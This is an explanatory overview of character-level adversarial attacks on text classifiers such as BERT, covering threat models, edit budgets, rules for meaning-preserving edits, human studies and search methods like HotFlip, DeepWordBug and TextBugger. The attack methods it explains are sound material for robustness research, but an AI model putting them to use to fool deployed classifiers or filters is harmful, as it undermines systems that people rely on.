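# Character-level adversarial edits against text classifiers: robustness evaluation and adversarial training

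## Text classifiers, tokens and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of categories: positive or negative for a film review, sports or business for a news story. Small changes of spelling can alter its answer. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, give the example of a one-line film review, "it 's a charming and often affecting journey ." (the odd spacing comes from the dataset). A version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the line positive after further training on film reviews. Replace the "c" of "charming" with a percent sign, so that the line begins "it 's a %harming", and the same model labels it negative. Most readers would take the percent sign for a slip of the finger. (The edit happens to leave the word "harming"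 standing, which may have helped.)

A character-level edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character in a text. Researchers study how few of these edits are needed to change a classifier's output, how to find the edits that change it, and whether classifiers can be made less sensitive to them. Such edits are common outside research too. People often make typing mistakes, and some misspell words on purpose, as spammers did long before anyone tested misspellings on neural networks.

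### Scores and losses

A classifier computes more than a label. For a text $S$ and $o$ possible classes it produces $o$ numbers, $f(S)_1, \dots, f(S)_o$, one score per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f(S)_i}}{\sum_j e^{f(S)_j}}$$

People usually read these as probabilities, or as the classifier's confidence in each class.

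A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, given the correct class $y$. The usual choice for classification is the log-loss, also known as cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$. It is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on the correct class and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss on fixed texts, whereas an attacker changes the text to increase the loss with the parameters fixed.

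*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) shows how changing one letter can affect these quantities. Its classifier sorted news stories by topic and gave a probability of 57% to "World" for a sentence about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, the South African township. After the researchers changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier gave 95% to "Sci/Tech". That left at most 5% for "World", so the log-loss rose from about 0.56 to at least 3.0.

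Attackers often prefer a different loss, the margin between the best wrong class and the right one:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(S), y) = \max_{\hat{y} \neq y} f(S)_{\hat{y}} - f(S)_y$$

The highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score is negative while the correct class leads and reaches zero when the label is about to flip. Log-loss has no fixed value at which the label flips. With four classes, a probability of 40% on the correct class gives a correct prediction if the other three have 20% each, but a wrong one if one of them has 45%.

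### From characters to tokens

The network inside BERT operates on tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words or pieces of words. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and computes its scores from the sequence of embeddings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write this as $f(S) = \hat{f}(G(S)\,T)$, where $G$ is the tokenizer, $T$ is a table with one row per token, and $\hat{f}$ is the rest of the network. Two spellings of a word that differ by one letter may share no rows of $T$.

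BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of a word, repeats this on the remainder, and marks each continuing piece with "##". This tends to split correctly spelled words sensibly. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), "communicates" is missing from the vocabulary, so it becomes "communicate" and "##s". The misspelling "natuee", for "nature", becomes "nat", "##ue" and "##e", none of which has much to do with nature. The position of the mistake matters. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example of "robustnesss", which WordPiece splits into "robust", "##ness" and "##s", so a mistake at the very end leaves the informative pieces intact.

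Common words have the most to lose, because they often have a token to themselves. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the word "development" is one token. Delete the "p" and the tokenizer returns "de", "vel" and "oment"; insert an "f" after the "l" in the original and it returns "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". The model has to recover the meaning of "development" from a sequence that includes an elf. (Tokenizers differ here, and *TokSuite* (2025) links whole-word tokens to greater sensitivity to noise.)

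Classifiers that don't use word pieces still have this problem. The classifier in *HotFlip* built its representation of each word from the letters, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found the words whose representations were closest to those of misspelt words. For "loral", an edit of "local", the nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral". For "taln", an edit of "talk", they were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent".

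An older and cruder design looks up whole words and replaces every unknown one with the same placeholder. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found it the hardest of their designs to attack. Nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" becomes the same placeholder, so an attacker has few distinct inputs to try, whereas a model that works on word pieces or letters receives a new input for each misspelling. Under random rather than deliberate misspellings, however, *Noisy Text Data* reports that BERT did even worse with whole words than with WordPiece. The comparison is a little unfair to whole words, since BERT had learned its embeddings with WordPiece before the switch.

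### Adversarial examples and threat models

Clean accuracy is the share of unedited texts that a model classifies correctly. The BERT model from the opening example has a clean accuracy of 92.43% on 872 film-review sentences, with 806 classified correctly and 66 incorrectly. An attacker doesn't need to edit those 66, because the model already gets them wrong. Let $y$ be the correct label of a text $S$, and let $k$ be the number of edits allowed. An adversarial example is a text $S'$, made from $S$ with at most $k$ edits, such that the model assigns $y$ to $S$ but a different label to $S'$. This definition assumes that $y$ is still the correct label for $S'$, which is usually a safe assumption when only one or two characters change.

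"The number of edits allowed" belongs to the threat model, the statement of which edits an attacker may make, how many, and what the attacker can see of the model. Published threat models differ a good deal:

- Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker change up to 10% of the characters, but not in a way that produced another word in the vocabulary.
- Pruthi and colleagues allowed one or two edits per sentence, never to the first or last letter of a word and never in words shorter than four letters. They also counted a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit.
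- Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed edits anywhere, using any character that occurs in the dataset, up to ten per text and twenty for news stories.

The last of these allows "%harming", but the rules of Pruthi and colleagues forbid it because it changes the word's first letter. The same classifier can therefore be robust by one paper's standard and fragile by another's, and both results can be correct.

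What the attacker can see matters as much as what the attacker is allowed to do. An attacker with full access to the model, the "white-box" setting, is in the strongest position because they can compute gradients. A gradient shows how fast the loss would change with each number in the input. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to estimate the effect of every possible single-character replacement from one forward and one backward run of the classifier. An attacker who sees only the scores has to submit edited texts and compare the results. This takes more queries but still shows progress: if an edit lowers the score for "World" from 57% to 51%, it is worth keeping. The same edit looks useless to an attacker who sees only labels, because the answer is still "World". This "hard-label" setting is still an active research topic (*OASIS* (2026) is a recent example). The term "black-box" commonly covers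 both the score-only and label-only settings, so it is worth checking which one an author means.

Random typos test how well a classifier handles careless typing on average, while chosen edits test its worst case. The two results can differ widely because a film-review sentence of average length (about 106 characters) allows up to roughly 12,000 different single edits, and an attacker needs only one that works. *Adv-BERT* compares the two directly on a BERT model with a clean accuracy of 92.9% on film reviews. One typo in a randomly picked word reduced accuracy to 86.1%. One typo in the word with the largest gradient, roughly the word that mattered most to the output, reduced it to 69.0%, while one in the word with the smallest gradient reduced it only to 91.7%.

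Even the 69.0% was not a true worst case, because the method used the gradient to pick the word and did not try every misspelling. The gradient rule was also not a very good one, since random placement did more damage at seven or more typos per sentence. Pruthi and colleagues tried every edit their rules permitted on their own BERT model, and a single edit reduced its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of typo, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but one would expect the exhaustive search to produce the lower accuracy.

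### The datasets

Most of the experiments on classifiers use some of the same five public datasets:

- SST-2: single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative.
- AG-News: news items in four classes (World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech), with 120,000 texts for training and 7,600 for testing.
- MNLI: pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.
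- QNLI: a question and a sentence, where the task is to decide whether the sentence answers the question.
- RTE: pairs again, with a yes-or-no decision on whether the second follows from the first; the test set in Abad Rocamora and colleagues has only 277 pairs, so a handful of texts can move a percentage.

On the three datasets of pairs, Abad Rocamora and colleagues edit only one member of each pair, the hypothesis, and leave the other alone.

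### How the field began, and why it came back

An early warning came from machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, gave misspelt French, German and Czech to systems that translated into English. They collected real mistakes from sources such as Wikipedia edits and learners' essays, and misspelt every word that had a recorded error, about 40% of the words in the German test. Nematus, a leading German system, fell from 34.2 to 10.7 on BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. It fell to 0.6 when one letter in every word was replaced by a neighbour on the keyboard. A German speaker easily translated a heavily scrambled sentence that Nematus left mostly untranslated. These errors were numerous but not chosen to mislead the systems. A month later, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a small number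 of carefully chosen edits. Their gradient-based attack on a news classifier changed 4.18% of the characters on average and fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. Two later attacks, DeepWordBug in 2018 and TextBugger in 2019, identified the most important words in a text and misspelt them.

Interest in character-level attacks then declined, largely because correcting the spelling before classification looked like an easy defense. In an early test, Belinkov and Bisk ran Google's spell-checker over German text with natural errors, and Google Translate's score rose only from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 on clean text. But purpose-built correctors, beginning with that of Pruthi and colleagues, did much better, and character attacks came to seem like a solved problem. They were also hard to combine with the gradient methods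 that had worked well on images. Many researchers moved to token-level attacks, which replace, insert or delete whole words or tokens, usually with near-synonyms.

Replacing words with near-synonyms often changes the meaning of a sentence. On the review from the opening example, a token-level attack called TextGrad produced "it's a dangerous and often affecting travelling." The classifier switched to negative, which was arguably correct. TextGrad's developers reported that 56.5% of their attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues returned to character-level edits for this reason, and they also found that much of the correctors' success came from restrictions on the attacker, such as the ban on changing first letters. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which deals with models that match images to text, also uses character-level edits because token-level ones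 so often fail to preserve meaning.

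## The edit budget and the meaning of an edited text

An attacker can turn "good" into "god" in one edit by deleting an "o", or in two by deleting the "d" and then replacing the second "o" with a "d". To avoid this ambiguity, researchers use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character-level edits that turns one text into another. Vladimir Levenshtein, a Soviet mathematician, introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. The edit budget, $k$, is the largest Levenshtein distance that the threat model allows between the original text and the attacked one.

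A budget like this is easy to state and check, but it is harder to tell whether the edited texts it allows still mean what the original meant. If the meaning has changed, the classifier's new label may be correct.

### Computing the distance

A short recursion finds the distance without trying every route. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of a text $S$ and the first $j$ characters of a text $S'$. If one of the two pieces is empty, the only sensible route is to delete or insert everything, so $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. Otherwise, compare the last character of each piece:

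$$D(i,j)=\begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j-1) & \text{if } S_i = S'_j\\[4pt] 1+\min\{D(i-1,\,j),\; D(i,\,j-1),\; D(i-1,\,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Matching characters add nothing to the edit distance. If the characters differ, the shortest sequence of edits ends with a deletion, an insertion or a replacement, which correspond in that order to the three terms inside the minimum.

In the full table for "form" and "from" below, each cell holds the distance between the letters of "form" down to that row and the letters of "from" up to that column.

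| | (empty) | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Take the cell in row "r" and column "o", which compares "for" with "fro". The last letters differ, and the cells above, to the left and diagonally up to the left all hold 1, so this cell gets 1 + 1 = 2. The bottom-right cell compares the whole words. Both end in "m", so it copies the 2 from its diagonal neighbour, and the distance is 2. (One route is to delete the "o" and insert it again after the "r".)

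### Other ways of counting

The Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbouring characters as one edit, so "form" and "from" are at distance 1. This is reasonable because most people would call that one mistake, and because Frederick Damerau reported in 1964 that over 80% of the spelling errors he had examined came from a single insertion, deletion, replacement or swap. Plain Levenshtein distance counts a swap as two edits, even in common misspellings such as "recieve". Pruthi and colleagues counted a swap as one edit, so their one-edit attacks include some texts that lie outside a Levenshtein budget of $k=1$.

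Replacement-only distance, also known as Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It can't describe a missing or extra letter, and it can greatly exaggerate the difference between two texts when letters shift position. "Stone" and "tones" differ in all five positions, but their Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting the "s" at the front and inserting one at the end turns the first into the second. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that earlier methods for proving robustness mostly handled only replacements because they needed fixed-length inputs.

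A budget of one edit per word allows twenty edits in a twenty-word sentence, far more than a text-wide budget of $k=2$. But the text-wide budget lets the attacker put both edits into the same word, which the per-word budget rules out. Neither threat model contains the other, so a result under one is weak evidence about the other.

The number of edits between two texts depends on what counts as a character. Computers usually store text as Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number, and a program may compare these numbers or the bytes that encode them. The Cyrillic letter "о" looks like the Latin "o" but takes two bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding, while the Latin letter takes one. Replacing one with the other is one edit if the program compares characters and two if it compares bytes. An accented "é" can be a single Unicode character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, so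 two texts that look identical can be two edits apart.

### All the texts within the budget

For a text $S$ and an alphabet $\Gamma$ (the set of characters the attacker may use), the texts within budget form the set

$$\mathcal{S}_k(S,\Gamma)=\{S' : d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')\le k\}.$$

Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a classifier $k$-robust at $S$ if it gives every text in this set the same label as $S$. This is a much stronger property than surviving an attack, because an attack tries only some of the texts. The definition doesn't mention the correct label, however. A program that labels every text "positive" is $k$-robust everywhere, for every $k$. To exclude this sort of success, the 2025 paper requires the score of the correct class $y$ to stay ahead throughout the set:

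$$f(S')_y-\max_{\hat{y}\ne y} f(S')_{\hat{y}}>0 \quad\text{for every } S'\in\mathcal{S}_k(S,\Gamma).$$

Robust accuracy is the share of texts for which this condition holds.

How many texts does such a set contain? Take "good" with the 26 lowercase letters and $k=1$. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a neat device for the count. Write a blank in every gap, including the two ends:

·g·o·o·d·

A four-letter word with a blank at each end and between each pair of adjacent letters has $2\times4+1=9$ places. An edit changes one place to a letter or a blank, then removes all the remaining blanks. Turning a blank into a letter is an insertion, turning a letter into a blank is a deletion, and turning one letter into another is a replacement. Each place has 27 options (26 letters and the blank), so there are at most $27\times 9=243$ results.

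The exact number is a little smaller because some options coincide:

- Insertions: 5 gaps and 26 letters make 130 combinations, but only 126 distinct texts. An extra "g" before or after the existing "g" gives "ggood" either way, the same happens with "d", and an extra "o" in any of three gaps gives "goood".
- Replacements: each of the 4 letters can become any of 25 others, which makes 100.
- Deletions: "ood", "god" and "goo". There are only three, because deleting either "o" gives "god".
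- The original, which needs no edit.

The total is 230. The bound is 13 higher because it includes four repeated insertions, one repeated deletion and eight extra copies of "good".

With a second edit, each of these texts becomes a new starting point. The text may now have five letters and so 11 places, and the upper bound grows to $243\times 27\times 11=72{,}171$. That overcounts considerably, but two insertions alone already produce 9,526 different six-letter strings. A third edit raises the bound to about 25 million. For any text and any alphabet of more than one character, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also give a lower bound,

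$$|\mathcal{S}_k(S,\Gamma)|\;\ge\;\frac{|\Gamma|^{k+1}-1}{|\Gamma|-1},$$

which for 26 letters is 27, then 703, then 18,279. It is a very loose bound, but it settles the point that growth in $k$ is exponential: each additional edit multiplies the size of the set.

For real sentences, the number of possible edited texts soon grows too large to test a classifier on all of them. An average film-review sentence allows up to about 12,000 single edits. If we treat the edits as independent and ignore their order, two edits give roughly 70 million texts, three give about 300 billion, and ten (the usual budget of Abad Rocamora and colleagues) give something like $10^{34}$.

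The rules of the threat model change these sizes as much as the budget does. In the 2025 experiments, the largest set at $k=1$ held 33,742 texts for SST-2, the film reviews, and 85,686 for AG-News. A 2019 project only allowed replacing a character with one from a nearby key, and its largest sets held 206 and 722 texts, respectively. The two projects prepared their data separately, so the ratio is approximate, but the smaller sets are less than 1% of the size of the larger ones. A classifier can be robust to every nearby-key replacement and still be untested on nearly all the texts that one arbitrary edit can produce.

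### When one edit changes the meaning

Some single-character edits are harmless, but others reverse the meaning of a sentence. Replacing "the sound is now good" with "the sound is not good" changes the correct label from positive to negative, so a classifier that switches to "negative" is correct. The new sentence reads normally, so no reader would suspect a typo.

Suppose two texts are one edit apart and have different correct labels. A classifier that is 1-robust at either text must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Training cannot fix this, because robustness and accuracy conflict on such pairs. Attacks tend to find these pairs because they search for edits that change the classifier's output. As a classifier gets better at processing English, edits that change the correct label may account for a larger share of its apparent failures.

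Changing "good" to "food" is less clear-cut, because whether the edit is valid depends on the surrounding text. In "a food film with a fine cast", most readers would guess that the writer meant "good". In a restaurant review, "good service" becomes "food service", an ordinary, neutral phrase. If the only labels are positive and negative, neither is correct for the edited phrase, so the edit is dubious.

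Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that one edit generally changes the meaning less in a longer text. If a long review calls a film "exc@llent" and then spends two hundred words praising the acting and the music, a reader still understands it, and a classifier has plenty of other evidence. They tested small classifiers on every text at $k=1$. The news items on which the classifiers always kept the correct label averaged 248 characters, compared with 221 for the rest. For film reviews, the averages were 110 and 93. This evidence is indirect because it comes from classifiers rather than readers. Still, one might have expected the opposite result, since a longer text gives an attacker more edits to choose from.

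Replacing the Latin "a" in "charming" with the Cyrillic "а" leaves the word looking the same in most fonts. The Levenshtein distance is 1, the same as between "now" and "not". Changing "film" to "movie" takes five edits but keeps the meaning. Levenshtein distance measures how much the characters differ, so it is only a rough guide to how much the meaning differs.

### The alphabet

$\Gamma$ determines whether the Cyrillic letter is a permitted edit. If $\Gamma$ contains only the 26 lowercase letters, an attacker can't write the Cyrillic "а" or "%harming". If it also contains the space character, one insertion can turn "notable" into "not able". If it contains all of Unicode, which has more than 150,000 characters, the upper bound for "good" at $k=1$ rises from 243 to over 1.3 million.

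Abad Rocamora and colleagues take the alphabet from each dataset, so the attack introduces no character that is foreign to the data. This sensibly prevents the attack from succeeding just by inserting symbols the model has never seen. It also means that the same edit may be allowed on one dataset but not on another, and that a classifier can be $k$-robust under this definition yet completely exposed to look-alike letters from outside the alphabet. In the 2025 paper, the researchers also convert capitals to lowercase before classification, so changing the case of a letter has no effect there. Robustness figures should therefore be reported with the alphabet as well as the edit budget.

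### The Pruthi-Jones constraints

Researchers have tried to keep edited texts meaningful by adding rules to the budget. The best-known rules come from Pruthi and colleagues (2019) and Jones and colleagues (2020), who built defenses against misspellings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call these the Pruthi-Jones constraints and trace their reasoning to research on how people read misspelt words. A "word" here is anything between two spaces.

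- **No second edit in a word.** One edit usually leaves enough of a word to recognize, while two can turn "great" into "groan". But people who misspell on purpose often change several letters of the same word, as in "fr33" for "free".
- **No edit to the first character.** This blocks "good" to "food" and "wave" to "pave". It also blocks "%harming", which most readers would understand.
- **No edit to the last character.** The ending often separates one word from another, as in "bad" and "bat". The price is that the rule ignores dropped endings, such as "wit" for "with".
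- **No edit in words of fewer than four characters.** Short words leave a reader little to reconstruct them from, and many are one edit away from another word: "not" is next to "now", "hot", "no" and "note". The rule protects negations. It also puts "bad", "sad" and "fun" out of reach, along with everyday typos such as "teh".
- **Lowercase English letters only.** Every edit then looks like an ordinary misspelling. Real texts contain capitals in the wrong place, stray punctuation, and digits that stand in for letters, and the rule excludes them all.

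Together, the constraints also rule out adding or removing spaces, even though people often write "alot" and "aswell", and the TextBugger attack inserts spaces.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues object that the rules protect the meaning of each word, whereas a classifier judges a whole text. An attacker can destroy the meaning of one word if the rest of the sentence still makes the opinion obvious. The objection matters in practice because much of the effectiveness of spelling correctors depends on these rules.

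The constraints also allow edits that change what a text is about. Changing "stop" to "shop", "bear" to "beer" or "bananas" to "bandanas" satisfies every constraint, because each edit keeps the first and last letters, uses only lowercase letters and changes a word of at least four characters just once.

### No new English words

A different rule addresses these cases directly by forbidding edits that create an English word absent from the original. It comes from 2024 work by Chanakya and colleagues on programs that generate images from text. They found that changing one character could turn one word into another, and the program then correctly drew a different object.

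*Robustness in Both Domains* gives examples from an attack that could make any two edits to an image caption. It changed "grizzly bear" to "grizzly beer", "stop sign" to "shop sign", and "a surf board on a wave" to "a smurf board on a pave". The generated images matched the altered captions, so it would be unfair to count them as failures of the image model. With the rule in place, the attack had to produce phrases like "scop sign" and "8hree teddy bears", which a reader can still work out.

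The rule's effectiveness depends on its dictionary. The researchers used the English word list from NLTK, a standard text-processing library, which lacks "grads" and "smurf", so the attack could still turn "grass" into "grads". A larger dictionary would catch more such edits but might contain so many rare words that the rule blocked harmless misspellings.

The check also differs slightly from the rule. The program counts the English words before and after each edit and accepts the edit only if the number falls. Replacing "bear" with "beer" leaves the count unchanged, so the program rejects it. It also rejects some edits that create no new word, such as a misspelling of a name that was never in the dictionary. The check is more lenient than the rule when deleting a space joins two dictionary words into another. Deleting the space in "not able", for example, produces "notable". The count falls,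 so the program accepts the edit, even though it creates a new word with nearly the opposite meaning.

Typing errors often produce real words, such as "form" for "from" or "then" for "than", and readers easily correct them from context. The no-new-word rule excludes these errors, so tests that follow it don't measure how a classifier handles them. The researchers apply the rule to image generation, image search and the training of their models, but not when testing text classification.

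The following table compares the two sets of rules on some of the edits above.

| Edit | Can a reader recover the meaning? | Pruthi-Jones constraints | No new English word |
|---|---|---|---|
| definitely → definately | yes | allow it | allows it |
| economy → econ0my | yes | forbid it | allows it |
| from → form | usually | allow it, as one swap | forbids it |
| good → food | depends on the text | forbid it | forbids it |
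| now → not | no | forbid it | forbids it |
| stop → shop | rarely | allow it | forbids it |
| surf → smurf | rarely | allow it | allows it |

The no-new-word rule is better at blocking edits that swap one word for another, which are the most serious threat to meaning. It also still lets attackers use symbols, digits and look-alike letters. It seems the more sensible restriction for testing classifiers, provided someone checks a sample of the edited texts, since an automatic rule will miss edits such as "smurf".

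### What readers make of edited texts

The case for character-level edits rests partly on a comparison with token-level attacks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues rely on a reported figure that 56.5% of *TextGrad* (2022) outputs change the meaning of the text, but a figure for one attack isn't enough to judge all token-level attacks.

In a broader test, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) showed 378 adults film and business reviews altered by nine word-level attacks that had fooled sentiment classifiers. Each participant saw nine altered texts, one from each attack. The first part of the questionnaire mixed five of these texts with five unaltered reviews in random order. Participants labelled each text positive or negative and said whether they thought a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

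Participants gave 71.86% of the attacked texts the correct label, compared with 88.78% of the originals. The researchers say that people would put 28.14% of the attacked texts in a different class. That somewhat overstates the attacks' effect, because participants also disagreed with the official label on about 11% of the original texts. The attacks account for the remaining 17 percentage points, roughly.

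The nine attacks differed widely. On texts from BAE and CLARE, participants chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence, and "bad" fits "a ___ film" as well as "good" does. Four others, including the widely used TextFooler, scored between 84% and 88%, with no statistically significant difference from the originals. So the general claim that word-level attacks change the meaning is too strong, at least if "meaning" refers to the label. (Participants were stricter about meaning in the ordinary sense. Asked whether attacked texts preserved the meaning of the originals, they gave an average of 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4.)

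Making the altered texts look natural was harder. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals, and every attack produced texts that looked clearly less natural than the untouched reviews. Replacing more words made participants more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they chose the correct label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of the experiment, arguing that people spot them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. They also list the human tests in earlier papers, few of which cover character-level attacks. TextBugger's developers recruited 297 participants but assessed naturalness only word by word, and DeepWordBug's developers ran no human tests.

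Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, did ask people about character edits. They selected 100 sentences from each of four datasets and had three judges label both the original and the attacked versions. The judges then tried to find the altered words and restore them. Two of the datasets, Yelp and AG-News, involve the classification of whole texts. In the other two, ATIS and SNIPS, the task is to pick out and label the important words in a request, such as the destination of a flight. (The paper's discussion names DBPedia in place of Yelp, apparently by mistake.)

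| | Yelp | AG-News | ATIS | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on originals | 91.2 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Score on attacked texts | 82.2 | 80.8 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| Altered words found | 92.4 | 93.4 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Altered words restored | 83.1 | 82.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits preserve the labels. That is a generous reading for Yelp and AG-News, where the judges' scores fell by 9.0 and 9.5 points. But the attack edited these texts heavily, averaging 18.5 edits per text on Yelp and 17.3 on AG-News. One attacked review praised a football team that could "still robk with six riigs, bacy!!!" Despite misspellings like these, the judges still got four in five texts right.

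The judges also found more than nine in ten of the altered words. Dyrmishi's participants, told exactly how many words to look for, found only 52.38% of the replaced ones. The groups read different texts under different instructions, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the two kinds of attack. Character edits are easy to see and usually easy to undo, while readers can miss a replaced word and lose part of the text's meaning. "Recoverable" would describe most character edits better than "imperceptible", a word that papers in this field often use, though "imperceptible" does fit look-alike letters.

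How much a single edit affects readers is less certain. The closest evidence comes from ATIS and SNIPS, where the attack made about two edits to each important word or phrase and the judges' scores fell by 2.7 and 4.2 points. For reviews and news at $k=1$, the average effect is probably small, given how well the judges coped with seventeen or eighteen edits. Some single edits can still change the meaning, for example by turning "now" into "not", and an attacker who tries every edit will find them.

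## How attacks search for the most damaging edits

Once the threat model fixes the alphabet and the edit budget, the attacker has a search problem. Among all the texts within distance $k$ of the original, they want the one with the highest loss:

$$\max_{S'\in\mathcal{S}_k(S,\Gamma)} \mathcal{L}(f(S'),y)$$

With the margin loss, the attacker can stop as soon as some text gets above zero.

Researchers usually report one of two figures for an attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If clean accuracy is 95% and adversarial accuracy is 19%, the attack succeeds on 76 of every 95 correctly classified texts, an ASR of 80%. Because attacks miss some adversarial examples, adversarial accuracy is only an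 upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Why the search is hard

The obvious method is to run the classifier on every text in the set. This is practical for short texts at $k=1$. The running times that Abad Rocamora and colleagues report work out at roughly 1,500 film-review sentences a second through BERT, on a single data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, the 12,000 or so single edits of an average sentence take eight seconds. All the combinations of two edits take about 13 hours, and three edits take more than six years. A clever algorithm can't remove the difficulty altogether either. The same paper cites a 2019 result that the search is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, which are far simpler than neural networks. (For an NP-hard problem, nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer and stays fast as the problem grows.)

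Attackers can alter an image by following the gradient in many small steps, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter. This doesn't work for characters, because no character is partway between "c" and "d".

BERT's tokenizer adds a second obstacle, because changing one letter can split a token into several. The tokenizer is a lookup procedure with no gradient of its own. A gradient can show how small changes to the original token's embedding affect the loss, but not how replacing that token with others would affect it.

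### HotFlip: estimating edits from gradients

The attack in *HotFlip* avoids the tokenizer by working only on classifiers that take characters as input. Such a classifier represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the entry for the character present is 1 and the others are 0. The gradient has a value for every entry, including those for absent characters.

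Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore estimate the change in the loss $J$ as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

where both derivatives are taken at the position of the edit. Suppose that at the last letter of "mood" the derivative is 1.5 for "P" and 0.2 for "d" (invented numbers). The estimated effect of writing "mooP" is then an increase of 1.3. One forward and one backward run of the classifier supply all the derivatives. For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, that is enough to rank all 6,900 replacements by subtraction.

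The ranking is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, not a jump from 0 to 1. The top-ranked replacement may therefore do less damage than one further down the list.

Insertions and deletions are harder to handle than replacements. An extra letter pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of replacements and adds up their estimated effects. It then divides the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of replacements, so that edits near the start of a long word don't score higher merely because they move more letters. In the experiments, about 80% of the chosen edits were replacements, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

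HotFlip uses a beam search to find several edits that work together. It keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts, extends each by one edit, and again keeps the best ten. With a beam of $b$ texts and $r$ edits, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the loss exactly for every candidate would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. For ten texts, four edits, 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, the beam search takes about 40 passes in each direction, while exact measurement would take about 280,000 forward passes. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried a greedy search, which keeps only the best text at each step, but it worked less well, particularly when they required the classifier to be confident in its wrong answer.

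HotFlip is very cheap, but its character edits need a character-level classifier, and most later classifiers use word pieces. It also needs white-box access.

### DeepWordBug and TextBugger: ranking the words first

DeepWordBug needs only the classifier's scores, so it works with any tokenizer. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) describe its two stages in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*. The attack first perturbs the words and ranks them by how much the scores change. It then puts a typo into the highest-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting a letter, with the details chosen at random.

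DeepWordBug finds sensible places to attack but wastes many of them, because it doesn't compare the possible misspellings of a word, and some do far more damage than others. In an example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, it edited a news item about pension talks at the engineering firm Turner & Newall. It changed "talks" to "alks" in one place and "tacks" in another, and also produced "disppointed" and "GFederal", but BERT still classified the item as business news.

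TextBugger searches more thoroughly in the second stage. It generates a random sample of typos for each important word and keeps the most damaging one. It can also use a similar word instead of a typo. In the same news item, it changed "talks" to "conversation" and "Unions" to "Associations", which flipped the label to Sci/Tech. These substitutions are token-level changes, so TextBugger's results only partly reflect the effect of misspellings.

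TextBugger also inserts characters that the tokenizer doesn't know. BERT's tokenizer replaces a word containing them with a placeholder for unknown text, so the classifier can't see the word. Nearly half of TextBugger's attacked news items contained at least one placeholder, as did 29% of its attacked film reviews. DeepWordBug produced no placeholders.

Both attacks rank the words once, at the start. If the first typo makes a different word important, the order doesn't change.

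### Trying every permitted edit

Pruthi and colleagues skipped the ranking. Their attack runs the classifier on every version of the text that one allowed edit can produce, keeps the most damaging edit, and repeats from the edited text until the label flips. When only one edit is allowed ($k=1$), the attack always finds an adversarial example if its rules permit one.

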